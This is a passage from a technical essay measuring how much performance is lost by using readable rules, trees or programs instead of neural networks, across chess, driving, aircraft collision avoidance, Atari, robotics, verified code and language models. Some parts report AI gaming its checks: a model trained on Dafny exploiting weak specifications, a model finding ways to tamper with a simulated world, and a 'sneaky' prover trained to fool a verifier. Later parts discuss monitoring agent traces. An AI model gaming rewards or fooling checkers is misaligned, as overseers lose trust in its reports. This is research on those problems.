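This comparison is cleaner than the one in Go because the rest of the engine stayed almost the same. Neglect of the handwritten function is also unlikely to explain the loss. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, compares releases in fast games from one set of openings. Versions 8 to 11, all with handwritten evaluation, gained 231 points in total. Version 12, which introduced the network, gained another 174, although it also included other improvements.

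The gap had widened to about 250 points by August 2023, when the developers deleted the handwritten function from the code, according to a passage from the project's wiki in *SF wiki exploration*. That gap corresponds to an expected score of 19 per cent for the handwritten function. Sutton's argument predicts this widening, but the comparison had also become less fair because developers had stopped working on the handwritten function and had tuned the search to suit the network. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the handwritten function, used two networks, the smaller one for positions that are easy to judge.

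Searching longer can make up for a weaker evaluation. In an older test on the wiki, eight times the thinking time added 218 points, or about 73 points per doubling. At that rate, the handwritten function would have needed about 2.4 times as long to make up the 93-point gap of 2020, and about eleven times as long to make up a gap of 250.

These figures are rough because extra time helps less once the search is deep. Version 14 needed about six times as long as version 17 to play equally well in ten-second games, but about sixteen times as long in one-minute games. Both versions use networks and the newer one also searches better, so the test is only indirect evidence about handwritten evaluation.

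Engines can use tables that give the exact result of every endgame position with up to six pieces. These tables added about 16 points to the last version with handwritten evaluation and between 3 and 11 points to the next four versions, which used a network. The network had apparently learned some of the information in the tables that search did not supply, while the older engine often had to reach a simple endgame before it could evaluate it correctly.

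The loss is much smaller in chess than in Go, probably because a few concepts summarise a chess position fairly well and search corrects many of the errors. Silver and colleagues note that searching with an approximate evaluation had already produced superhuman play in chess but had failed in Go. Comparing Stockfish's handwritten version only with human players would have shown no loss.

### Driving

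In driving, a simple rule beat the learned planners of its time. The nuPlan benchmark, which is based on recordings of real traffic, tests planners in two ways. In an open-loop test, the planner predicts where the human driver went next, and its prediction has no effect on what happens afterwards. In a closed-loop test, the planner steers a simulated car, so each decision affects the situations the car faces later.

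The rule is the intelligent driver model, or IDM, which traffic researchers developed to describe how one car follows another:

```
acceleration = a × [ 1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)² ]
s* = s₀ + v T + v Δv / (2 √(a b))
```

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car in front and Δv the speed at which it is closing that gap. The desired gap s* depends on a minimum distance s₀ and a time gap T. The constant a is the car's normal acceleration, and b is its comfortable braking rate.

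Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres behind another, and would travel at 15 on an empty road. Suppose also that s₀ is 2 metres, T is 1.5 seconds, a is 1 and b is 2. If both cars are travelling at the same speed, the desired gap is 17 metres and the car accelerates at 0.08 metres per second squared. If the car in front is travelling at only 5 metres per second, the desired gap grows to 35 metres and the car brakes at 2.2 metres per second squared. An engineer can check the whole car-following rule with calculations like these.

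*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that planners trained on human driving did best in the open-loop test, but the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) scored highest in the closed-loop test. The learned planners drifted into situations absent from their training data, as the theory of imitation learning predicts. Adding varied data and training in closed loop did not solve the problem.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) improved on IDM with a planner called PDM, then added a learned component to predict the car's longer-term path. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) reports that this hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. The learned component corrected only the more distant points of the planned path, so it had little influence on how the simulated car drove.

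The measured loss from using a rule was therefore negative, because the way the learned planners were trained left them worse than the rule. A large enough network could reproduce IDM almost exactly, but training by imitation did not produce one that did.

The test also favoured the rule. In the version with reactive traffic, the other cars followed a similar IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* warns that this may have given the IDM planner an unfair advantage. PDM never changed lanes. Attempts to do so often ended in a collision while the car was between two lanes, and the benchmark penalises collisions heavily. Objects could also appear suddenly in front of a planner that drove faster than the human in the recording. All the results came from this one simulator. On real roads, developers had demonstrated learned planners and still found rule-based ones hard to deploy.

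These results describe the imitation planners of 2023, and better training could reverse the ranking. The rule's success makes sense because it covers lane following and distance keeping, which depend on a few measured quantities and let the car correct a small error a moment later. The planners also received a map and the positions of other road users, so the comparison leaves out the work of recognising them in camera images. Merging into dense traffic or negotiating with another driver would be a much harder test for such a rule.

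### Aircraft collision avoidance

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots of an imminent collision when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It issues either a traffic advisory, which points out another aircraft, or a resolution advisory, which tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) traces the development of the established system, TCAS II, over several decades and notes that Congress required it in the United States after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California.

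Slides from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, set out its logic in three steps:

1. Alert if the time to the closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both below set thresholds.
2. Choose to climb or descend, whichever gives the larger miss distance.
3. Choose the lowest vertical speed that should achieve the required separation.

Suppose two aircraft are seven nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, so they will meet in 28 seconds. Ours is due to pass 200 feet above the other, and the required separation is 600 feet. Climbing would separate them more than descending. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, 23 seconds remain to gain another 400 feet, which requires climbing at about 1,040 feet per minute. The system would pick the lowest available climb rate above that.

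The rule's weakness is that it projects the present motion forwards. For example, an aircraft may be climbing at 2,000 feet per minute and planning to level off 1,000 feet below another. When it is 1,400 feet below, a straight projection puts it only 400 feet below half a minute later. TCAS II may then issue an advisory, although the aircraft is about to level off. Such encounters are the main source of unwanted advisories in Europe.

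Its replacement, ACAS X, treats the problem as a Markov decision process. A computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach and calculates the expected cost of every available action in every state:

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × min C(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost of an alert or a collision, P is the probability of each next state, and the minimum is over the next action a′. The aircraft carries the finished table. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015), the system estimates once a second which states the aircraft may be in, weights their costs in the table by probability, and picks the action with the lowest total.

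Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the other aircraft will level off and a 30 per cent chance that it won't. Staying silent carries a penalty of 0 in the first case and 100 in the second, or 30 on average. Telling the pilot to climb carries penalties of 10 and 12, or 10.6 on average, so the system issues the advisory. If the chance of levelling off were 95 per cent, the average penalty for silence would be only 5 and the system would wait. The calculation is easy to follow, but the table covers about ten million states, according to the FAA slides, which is too many for anyone to read.

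Lincoln Laboratory reports that ACAS X reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by 59 per cent compared with TCAS II and unnecessary disruptive alerts by 25 per cent. A later, more detailed comparison by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, found a smaller gain in safety and a larger reduction in alerts. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) simulated close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, increased the safety benefit by 16 to 24 per cent when pilots followed their advisories and by about 47 per cent when one pilot did not, and it issued about 60 per cent fewer resolution advisories.

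TCAS II was still more effective than ACAS Xa's table between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a system and both pilots responded. ACAS Xa also issued resolution advisories in fewer very close encounters, 85 per cent compared with 97 per cent for TCAS II. EUROCONTROL found that the encounters without an advisory all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and that the missing advisories did not make collisions more likely.

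These relative gains start from a very low risk. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) ran the current version of TCAS II through 500,000 simulated encounters. When both aircraft responded, the risk of a near collision was 1.59 per cent of the risk without the system, so the readable rule had already removed more than 98 per cent of that risk. If the 59 per cent reduction applied to this case, near collisions would fall from about 16 to 7 for every thousand that would occur without the system. The absolute gain is small, but it matters a great deal because one collision can kill hundreds of people.

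Better data explain part of the improvement. The safety gain ranged from 16 to 24 per cent, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its own position, which ACAS Xa can use to track it more accurately. Most of the gain remained without such broadcasts, but this remainder combines the effects of two changes. ACAS X replaced a short rule with a table, and it replaced expert judgement with optimisation against a model of uncertain pilots and sensors. Separating these effects would require optimising a short rule against the same model, which these comparisons did not do. The whole gain is therefore only an upper limit on the safety lost by using the readable form.

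Optimised logic still needed expert tuning. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson's *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* describes how developers optimised ACAS X for safety and fewer alerts, then tuned it further to make its behaviour acceptable to pilots and controllers. Experts now adjust the penalties used in the optimisation, and a computer works out the rule. The same paper describes the TCAS logic as difficult to modify, so a handwritten rule was not necessarily easy to maintain.

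### How regulators accepted an unreadable table

Regulators and their advisers judged ACAS Xa mainly by its behaviour in simulation. SESAR JU, the European partnership for air-traffic research, points out that ordinary flights produce too few serious encounters to test it on. EUROCONTROL therefore collected radar data from more than 12 million flight hours across nine countries. It recorded features such as miss distances and changes of course, then combined them at random to generate millions of realistic encounters. Operational experts and outside organisations with their own simulators checked samples of these encounters.

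EUROCONTROL then ran TCAS II and ACAS Xa through the same encounters. It varied the quality of the sensor data and whether pilots responded, and looked mainly for measures on which ACAS Xa was significantly worse. To be certified, ACAS Xa's table therefore had to perform at least as well as the rule it replaced, with no serious weakness in any type of encounter. EUROCONTROL concluded that ACAS Xa was acceptable for European operations.

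Other checks covered the software and equipment. The FAA's technical standard for ACAS Xa dates from February 2020. EUROCONTROL wrote two separate implementations of the logic in different programming languages, and both passed the tests required by the industry standard. The FAA had already flown a prototype through more than 120 encounter scenarios in 2013.

The quality of this evidence depends on the model that generated the encounters. The model reflects traffic from 2015 to 2018 and was not built to represent future operations, so EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service. EUROCONTROL's tests of the tracking software covered only tens of thousands of flight hours. Careful testing had missed two recent faults in the tracking software of TCAS II equipment, and finding and correcting them took more than a year.

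Engineers could read each rule in TCAS II, but they still needed simulation to learn how the rules behaved together. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) generated encounters with manoeuvres timed to create the worst situations for the system, then studied the failures.

*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) explains that the designers gave ACAS Xa the same kind of vertical advisories as TCAS II to limit retraining and confusion. A pilot can therefore understand an instruction to climb without knowing how the table produced it, but can't check whether it was the right one.

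The NTSB, the American accident investigator, now wants wider use of the optimised tables. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, it simulated a helicopter equipped with a version of ACAS X that is still under development, and the risk of a near collision fell by more than 50 per cent (NTSB, 2026). The board wants helicopters in the busiest airspace to carry this version once its standard is published (AIN, 2026). It also recommends moving new and existing aircraft from TCAS to ACAS X, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), an article from the American pilots' union ALPA.

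## Whether better search removes the loss

In several of the experiments so far, a good readable policy existed but training failed to find it. On the icy grid, for example, nearly nine-tenths of the imitation-trained tree's loss was search loss. If most tasks are like this, better search should bring readable policies close to the best networks, and Tegmark's plan to replace networks with proven software would reduce performance only slightly.

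### Training a tree directly on reward

Most of the trees described above learned by imitating a network. Trees can also be trained directly on the reward, but this often fails. Kohler, Akrour and Preux show why, using a 2021 method that treats building a tree as a separate task.

At each step, the learner can either move or run a yes-or-no test on the state, such as whether x is at most 1. Each result narrows down the states the learner could be in, and each move erases all the results. If the learner's policy always responds to the same results in the same way, the policy is a decision tree, with the moves as leaves.

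The learner must not see the state, or it would have no reason to ask anything. It therefore has to choose using partial information and no memory of earlier moves, which researchers call a memoryless policy for a partially observable task. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, even when all the rules of the task are known.

In the four-cell grid, an optimal tree needs only one test, whether x is at most 1. Suppose the learner starts at the top left. The test shows that it is in the left column, so it moves right and discards the result. It then repeats the test, which shows that it is in the right column, so it moves down to the goal.

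Before each first question, the learner knows only that it could be in any cell. Standard methods estimate how much reward each choice leads to and favour the one with the highest estimate. Moving down without asking is right in the top right-hand cell but achieves nothing in the bottom left-hand one. The estimated value of this move therefore depends on how often the learner is in each cell, which changes whenever the policy changes.

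Questions also use up steps during training, so the researchers add a bonus for asking them. Suppose the learner earns 1 point for every move it makes at the goal and 0.5 for every question. By their formulas, with a discount factor of 0.99, always moving right gets a training score of about 50, and the one-test tree that people want gets about 74. Choosing at random between right and down scores higher than both, at about 98, because it soon reaches the goal and never stops to ask.

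With this bonus, a standard method called Q-learning found the one-test tree in 3 per cent of runs. With access to the full state, it found the best policy in 50 per cent. Variants that used the full state only during training did better, though none found the tree reliably. The most common result was a policy that makes the same move everywhere. Since the one-test tree is optimal, the whole loss is search loss.

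The hidden state seems to be the main cause. On a small classification task, where the next case doesn't depend on the last answer, the same methods consistently found the best tree.

The researchers also tried to balance a pole on a cart with trees of at most two levels, where the maximum score was 200. Training on reward averaged 139 points with the best settings of one algorithm and 53 with the best settings of another. A few runs produced trees worth 160 or 175, but the most common trees were worth 12 points or less. Imitating a network typically gave a one-test tree worth 185, and the best imitation run found a tree with a perfect score:

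```
if the pole is turning right faster than 0.539:  push right
otherwise:  push towards the side the pole leans to
```

Training on the right objective therefore does not guarantee a better tree. Kohler, Akrour and Preux recommend that researchers focus on imitation or on trees whose shape is fixed in advance.

### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

Another way to search is to have a language model propose changes to a program. Random changes usually break a program, but a model trained on a lot of code mostly proposes sensible ones. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at Google DeepMind. The user supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. The system prompts language models with earlier programs and their scores, runs and scores the edited versions they propose, and includes the promising ones in later prompts.

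Google used the system to improve how its data centres assign jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs, even if half its processors are idle, so the idle processors are wasted. The search produced this rule for ranking the machines that could take a job:

```
c = processors the job needs / processors free on the machine
m = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine
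score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

The last two terms add to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ. The rule therefore favours a machine on which the job would use equal shares of the free processors and free memory. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 2.5 processors and 40 gigabytes free has c = 0.8 and m = 0.2, and scores −5.25. The job goes to the first machine. Placing it on the second would have left half a processor and 32 gigabytes free, a combination few other jobs could use.

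The search tested candidate rules in a simulator built from past records of Google's data centres. Engineers then tested the best rule on recent data that the search had not used, and deployed it across all the data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. According to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it had by then been in use for more than a year.

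Novikov and colleagues chose this rule over a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning. They report that the code performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy, but they give no figures for the network. The 0.7 per cent is the gain over Google's previous rule, so it doesn't show how close the new rule is to the best possible one.

Mistakes also do unusually little harm in this task. Google's scheduler first works out which machines can run the job, and the rule only ranks those, so a poor ranking wastes capacity but can't send a job to a machine that can't run it. The rule also needs only four numbers, all of which the scheduler already has.

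Similarly, the system found a rule for splitting large matrix multiplications into blocks. The operation ran 23 per cent faster on average with this rule than with the one experts had designed. In both cases, people had already written a readable rule but had missed a better one.

### Programs that play Atari games

In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write complete policies for six Atari games. The model received a list of the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and velocities, but no rules or examples of play. It wrote a Python program, which played one episode, and then revised the program based on the score and what had happened in the game. Each run allowed 20 episodes, and the researchers kept the best program from each run. The search began with some prior knowledge, since the model's training data almost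 certainly included text about games as famous as Pong.

On all six games, the programs beat neural networks trained for 100,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Against networks trained for 20 million steps, the programs won on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby and lost on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. On most games, the search for a program used fewer than 60,000 steps.

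Each run's score is its best single episode, which overstates how well a policy with erratic results performs. PPO is also not the strongest known method for Atari games, so the loss against the best unrestricted policy could be larger than in these comparisons.

In Pong, one revision raised the score from −8 to +18, where the maximum is 21. The earlier program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stopped within 8 pixels of it. The model saw that the paddle kept arriving late, and wrote this instead:

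```
target = ball height + 5 × ball's vertical velocity
if the paddle is more than 4 pixels above the target:  move down
if it is more than 4 pixels below the target:  move up
otherwise:  stay
```

Suppose the paddle is 5 pixels above the ball and the ball is falling by 3 pixels per step. The old program would not move the paddle. The new one aims 15 pixels below the ball's current position, so it moves the paddle down. A reader can also see that the rule ignores bounces, so when the ball is about to hit the bottom wall, the target may lie outside the playing area. The network trained for 20 million steps scored higher, and VIPER's much larger trees had already played Pong perfectly.

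The revisions often lowered the score. Of the 360 episodes across all runs, 72 per cent scored below the best so far in their run, and 28 per cent scored more than a quarter below the previous episode. None of the programs crashed or chose an impossible action. The model always revised its latest program instead of its best, so one bad change could lower the scores of several later attempts. In the median run, the best program was the fifth of the 20.

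The researchers also tested what happens when the rules of a game change. Programs for Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes, survived the full 20,000 steps of the test. The same programs, unchanged, also survived all the steps under stronger gravity, added drag or a narrower gap. In five cases where a program failed, a numerical search adjusted only its constants, which restored full survival in three. Adjusting the constants wasn't enough when gravity was reversed, because that requires different logic.

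### Robots and constants

A robot needs a precise force at each joint, and language models are poor at choosing precise numbers. For the simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues therefore had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, write only short formulas for 14 quantities, such as body tilt, forward speed and a rhythmic signal. They then fitted the weights that turn these quantities into forces, using the same random search that Mania and colleagues had used for linear policies. HalfCheetah has six joints, so there were 84 weights to fit.

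The resulting policies beat two other methods that use language models on nine of ten tasks. They also beat a planner with access to the true simulator on six. But none of these opponents was a strong neural network. Ringer and Tokic's networks for the first three robots below, and Cichocki's for Hopper, are a harder test, although the simulators may differ in detail:

| Robot | Program with fitted weights | Neural network |
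|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 321 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 3,917 |
| Hopper | 1,155 | 3,766 |

The program loses about 10 per cent on Swimmer and between 56 and 69 per cent on the others. These figures understate the loss on Hopper and Walker2d, which earn points at every step just for staying upright. In 1,000 steps, the Hopper policy travelled 1.46 metres and the Walker2d policy 3.12 metres. The humanoid earned 473 points but ended up 44 centimetres behind where it started.

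Mania and colleagues' linear policy scored more than 11,500 on a humanoid, so a far better policy without a neural network exists. But it has over 6,000 weights, while a policy that uses 14 quantities to control 17 joints has 238. The gap could be representation loss, if no 14 quantities are enough to make a humanoid walk well, or search loss, if the model picked the wrong ones. The model tried only six sets for each robot and got no feedback on how well one set worked before writing the next.

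Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, measured how much a program's constants affect its score. They ran the same search twice on five tasks, once with the constants the language model chose and once with a numerical search that tuned them for each program. Out of a maximum of 1,000 points, tuning raised the score from 533 to 591 on swinging up a pendulum, from 159 to 252 on a running robot, and from 34 to 153 on a model of a real four-legged robot. A program with the right structure can therefore score poorly because its constants are wrong. The final programs all had fewer than 35 lines, and those for the walking robots still scored far below the maximum. The language model was small, with 7 billion parameters, and a better one might find better structures.

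### A moon landing with a misleading success rate

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, applied a similar search to the simulated moon landing. Their best program has 59 lines and divides the descent into three bands of altitude. In the highest band it brakes only if the craft is falling faster than 1.0, in the middle band faster than 0.5, and near the ground faster than 0.2. It also corrects tilt and sideways drift. They compared it with a PPO network of about 10,000 coefficients after a similar amount of practice:

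| Policy | Average reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 144 | 70% |
| Network | 214 | 60% |

Guo and colleagues suggest that the program suits tasks where only success or failure matters. But they count a run as a success only if it earns at least 200 points, so a safe landing that wastes fuel can count as a failure. If successful runs averaged 250 points for both policies, the network's runs below 200 must have averaged 160, which is close to a success, and the program's about −105, which suggests crashes. The network would probably be safer for a real spacecraft.

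The ten-point lead in success rate is weak evidence. During the search, each program's score came from ten runs. If the final success rates did too, the lead is a single landing. Results also varied widely between searches. With about 45 calls to the language model instead of 200, the same method averaged 67 points over five searches, with a standard deviation of 56.

Telling the model in detail how its programs had failed made a large difference. Two other methods that gave it less detail averaged only 9 and 6 points with the same number of calls. All these searches used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so they probably overstate the search loss with current models.

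### Programs with proofs

Tegmark's proposal needs AI systems that can write a program together with a proof that it meets a specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on thousands of tasks. One task is to add two binary numbers. The specification requires the output to contain only zeros and ones, and its value to equal the sum of the inputs. The language model writes the program and the proof, a checker tests them, and the model can use the error messages to try again. The model was allowed five attempts on most tasks.

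Language models with no special training succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus, the tool used to check the Rust programs, both use an automatic solver for the routine parts of a proof, while Lean requires more of the proof to be written out. The sets of tasks also differ between languages, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

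These figures date from September 2025, and progress has been fast. On the easier job of proving that an existing Dafny program is correct, success had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, kept the same language model but raised success on a pilot set of Lean tasks from 46 to 69 per cent by splitting each proof into smaller goals and using the checker's messages to guide repairs. Results were still weak on a real cryptography library, where a proof depends on many other parts of the code.

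Tan also trained a model on Dafny tasks, using the checker's verdict as the reward, and the model's success rate rose from 2 to 58 per cent. Much of the gain came from exploiting specifications so weak that a program could satisfy them without doing the intended job. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the model make several attempts at each, the rate rose from 10 to 31 per cent.

The success rates measure how often AI can write software proven to meet a specification, not how well that software performs compared with a network. Most of the tasks involve writing a single function whose correct output can be defined exactly, but nobody can define good driving that way. A specification for a car could require it to keep a minimum distance from other vehicles, but a car that never moves might satisfy that requirement.

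### Where search still falls short

Every successful search above started from meaningful inputs, and Ahmed and colleagues list learning from pixels as outside their method's scope. A better program search does not correct errors in recognising objects, which in Boxing reduced performance far more than replacing the network with rules did.

Search also needs an automatic, reliable score. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments, because their system has to test thousands of candidates. Even an accurate score can contain too little information. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write policies for a game in which ten players share an orchard, and apples grow only if someone cleans the river. Too few cleaners and too many can give the same total reward, so the reward alone doesn't show which way to change the program. When Gemini 3.1 Pro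 was also given measures such as how equally the players shared the reward, its programs were 54 per cent more efficient.

A wrong score is worse, because a stronger search is more likely to find its flaws. In a separate test, Gallego told a model to look for ways to cheat, and it found five ways to tamper with the simulated world, which raised the measured reward as much as 59-fold. Gallego found no such cheating in the ordinary runs, but a search can exploit a badly chosen reward without tampering, as it did with the robots that earned points for standing still.

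Tasks that require looking ahead are harder to reduce to a program that reacts to the current state. *AutoHarness* (2026) compared Python policies with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting on 16 one-player text games. The programs won on three, lost on five and tied on eight, and cost almost nothing to run. The comparison left out two-player games because a policy for those often has to search through possible replies while it plays. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) tries to avoid that search by showing a language model its opponents' source code and asking for a program that beats them, which works only when the opponents are also programs.

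Finally, a search that rewards only performance does nothing to keep programs short. AlphaEvolve can write hundreds of lines, whereas its predecessor wrote 10 to 20. Novikov and colleagues note that a language model can grade each program for simplicity and add the grade to its score, but they don't report how this affects performance.

Short programs can also be harder to read than they look, because a reader has to notice redundant tests and inaccurate comments before the program's behaviour becomes clear. The published Flappy Bird program contains three tests whose results don't change what the bird does. In one of Bosio and colleagues' programs, two conditions check whether a distance is greater than a negative number, which is always true. A comment in the Pong program describes a prediction about ten steps ahead, but the code uses five.

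Ringer and Tokic measured how performance falls as trees get smaller, as did Cichocki. Ahmed, Bosio, Guo and their colleagues did not measure how performance changes with program length, so it is unknown how much of it their programs would keep under a strict length limit.

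## The cost of readable reasoning and sparse weights in language models

The most capable policies today are agents built on large language models, which can write software, operate a computer and carry out long tasks. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. In a Markov decision process, the state is that text, including any files and error messages, and the action is the next token. Language models can write short, readable programs for narrow tasks such as Pong, but nobody knows how to write a decision tree or program that does everything a language model can do.

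Researchers have therefore tried to make parts of these systems checkable. One approach changes the network so that people can trace how it does a simple task. Others leave the network unreadable but make its written solutions or reasoning easier to check.

### Setting most weights to zero

A network's weights are coefficients that control how strongly one internal quantity affects another. A weight of zero means no connection. In an ordinary language model almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron receives a little input from each of many others, and a single concept may involve many neurons that also have other functions.

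In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

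To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers each. In one task, the model has to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. They switched off as many internal units as they could, by freezing each at its average value, while keeping performance at a fixed standard, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The remaining part is called a circuit, and its size is the number of nonzero weights that connect its units.

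The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted Python code equally well. Gao and colleagues also checked that the circuits were responsible for the model's performance on the task. The model could still do the task with everything outside the circuit switched off, but did it very badly with only the circuit switched off.

The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where the model uses it.

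Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, then compares the average with a threshold. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.07. Two open brackets in 20 tokens average 0.10, so the model closes both, but in 100 tokens they average 0.02, so it closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and found that the full model makes it on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability make it too.

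A readable policy should let people find this kind of fault, but the researchers had read only a tiny part of the policy. They interpreted circuits for three of the 20 tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each circuit took about a day of work. A circuit also explains only what its units do on one task. The main units in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and those connections may matter on other text.

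Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If that ratio held at larger scale, a developer with a fixed amount of computation for training would get a sparse model only as capable as an ordinary one trained with 0.1 to 1 per cent of it.

With the total number of weights held constant, setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. But enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. The larger network can express everything the smaller one can, and its nonzero weights can go in more places.

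Several problems make the method hard to apply to the most capable models. Computer chips multiply full tables of numbers much more efficiently than tables with a few nonzero entries scattered through them. Training also must calculate an adjustment for every weight, including those at zero, and it leaves many neurons that do nothing. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to improve efficiency, but they think networks of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. One of their aims is to match the ability of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights.

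To lose less capability, developers can keep the ordinary model in use and train a sparse one alongside it as an explanation. Gao and colleagues connected two such models with "bridges", which convert internal values between them. They changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. The effect was weaker on a second task.

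This would lose no performance, because the ordinary model would stay in use. But people would be reading a stand-in, and would need to know that it matches the original in the cases that matter. A distilled tree that agrees with its network in 99 per cent of recorded states raises the same problem. Gao and colleagues suggest building stand-ins only for narrow, important areas of behaviour such as deception. They also concede that highly capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, as one would expect from Sutton's argument.

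### How checking a trace differs from checking a policy

The alternative is to check what the model writes in a trace, which is the record of one run, such as a solution to a problem or the reasoning before an action. A policy determines what happens in every state, so checking it also tells a person something about runs that haven't happened yet. For example, the nine numbers of the MountainCar policy were enough to prove that its first push is always to the right, while a thousand traces would show this only for the runs they recorded.

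If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, someone who reads 1,000 of its traces before approving it has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the problem. To catch it reliably, a monitor would have to read every trace before the agent's action takes effect, for as long as the agent is in use. The monitor is usually another language model, which nobody can read either.

A large advantage of traces is that they can be short even when no short policy exists. A model that solves school mathematics problems has billions of weights, but the solution to any one problem fits in a few lines. Requiring every solution to be readable therefore rules out far fewer capable policies than requiring the policy to be readable, so the representation loss should be smaller, at least on tasks where each answer has a short justification.

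### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Training a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on, especially on problems that the model often got wrong.

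Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a checker can tell whether it is correct, regardless of how the model arrived at it. To improve legibility, they trained two models against each other in a prover-verifier game. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover is instructed to play either a helpful role, in which it is rewarded for correct solutions that get high scores, or a "sneaky" role, in which it is rewarded for wrong solutions that get high scores. In each new round, the researchers train a new verifier on data that includes the prover's solutions from earlier rounds, so wrong solutions have to be subtler to get a high score.

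Ideally, the helpful prover would write only correct solutions, and the verifier would accept all of them and reject every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. No trained verifier achieves this fully. But attacks on the verifier took longer to succeed in later rounds, and people also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although training had used the small verifier and no human judges. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy for people to check as those written before training, and they were correct much more often.

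Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60 per cent for a model trained to produce legible solutions and about 80 per cent for one trained only for correctness. This gap of about 20 percentage points is the legibility tax.

The reward itself may explain part of the gap. Let s be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for other solutions to the same problem. In the helpful role, the reward is:

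```
 s    if the solution is correct and s is above 0
−s    if the solution is wrong and s is above 0
−1    if s is 0 or below
```

A correct solution that scores slightly below average therefore earns −1, while a wrong solution with s = 0.5 earns −0.5. Training can favour a wrong solution over a correct one if the verifier scores the wrong one higher. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because it worked better than one that always put correctness first. If the legibility tax comes partly from this compromise, that part is search loss and isn't evidence about whether readable solutions to the same problems exist.

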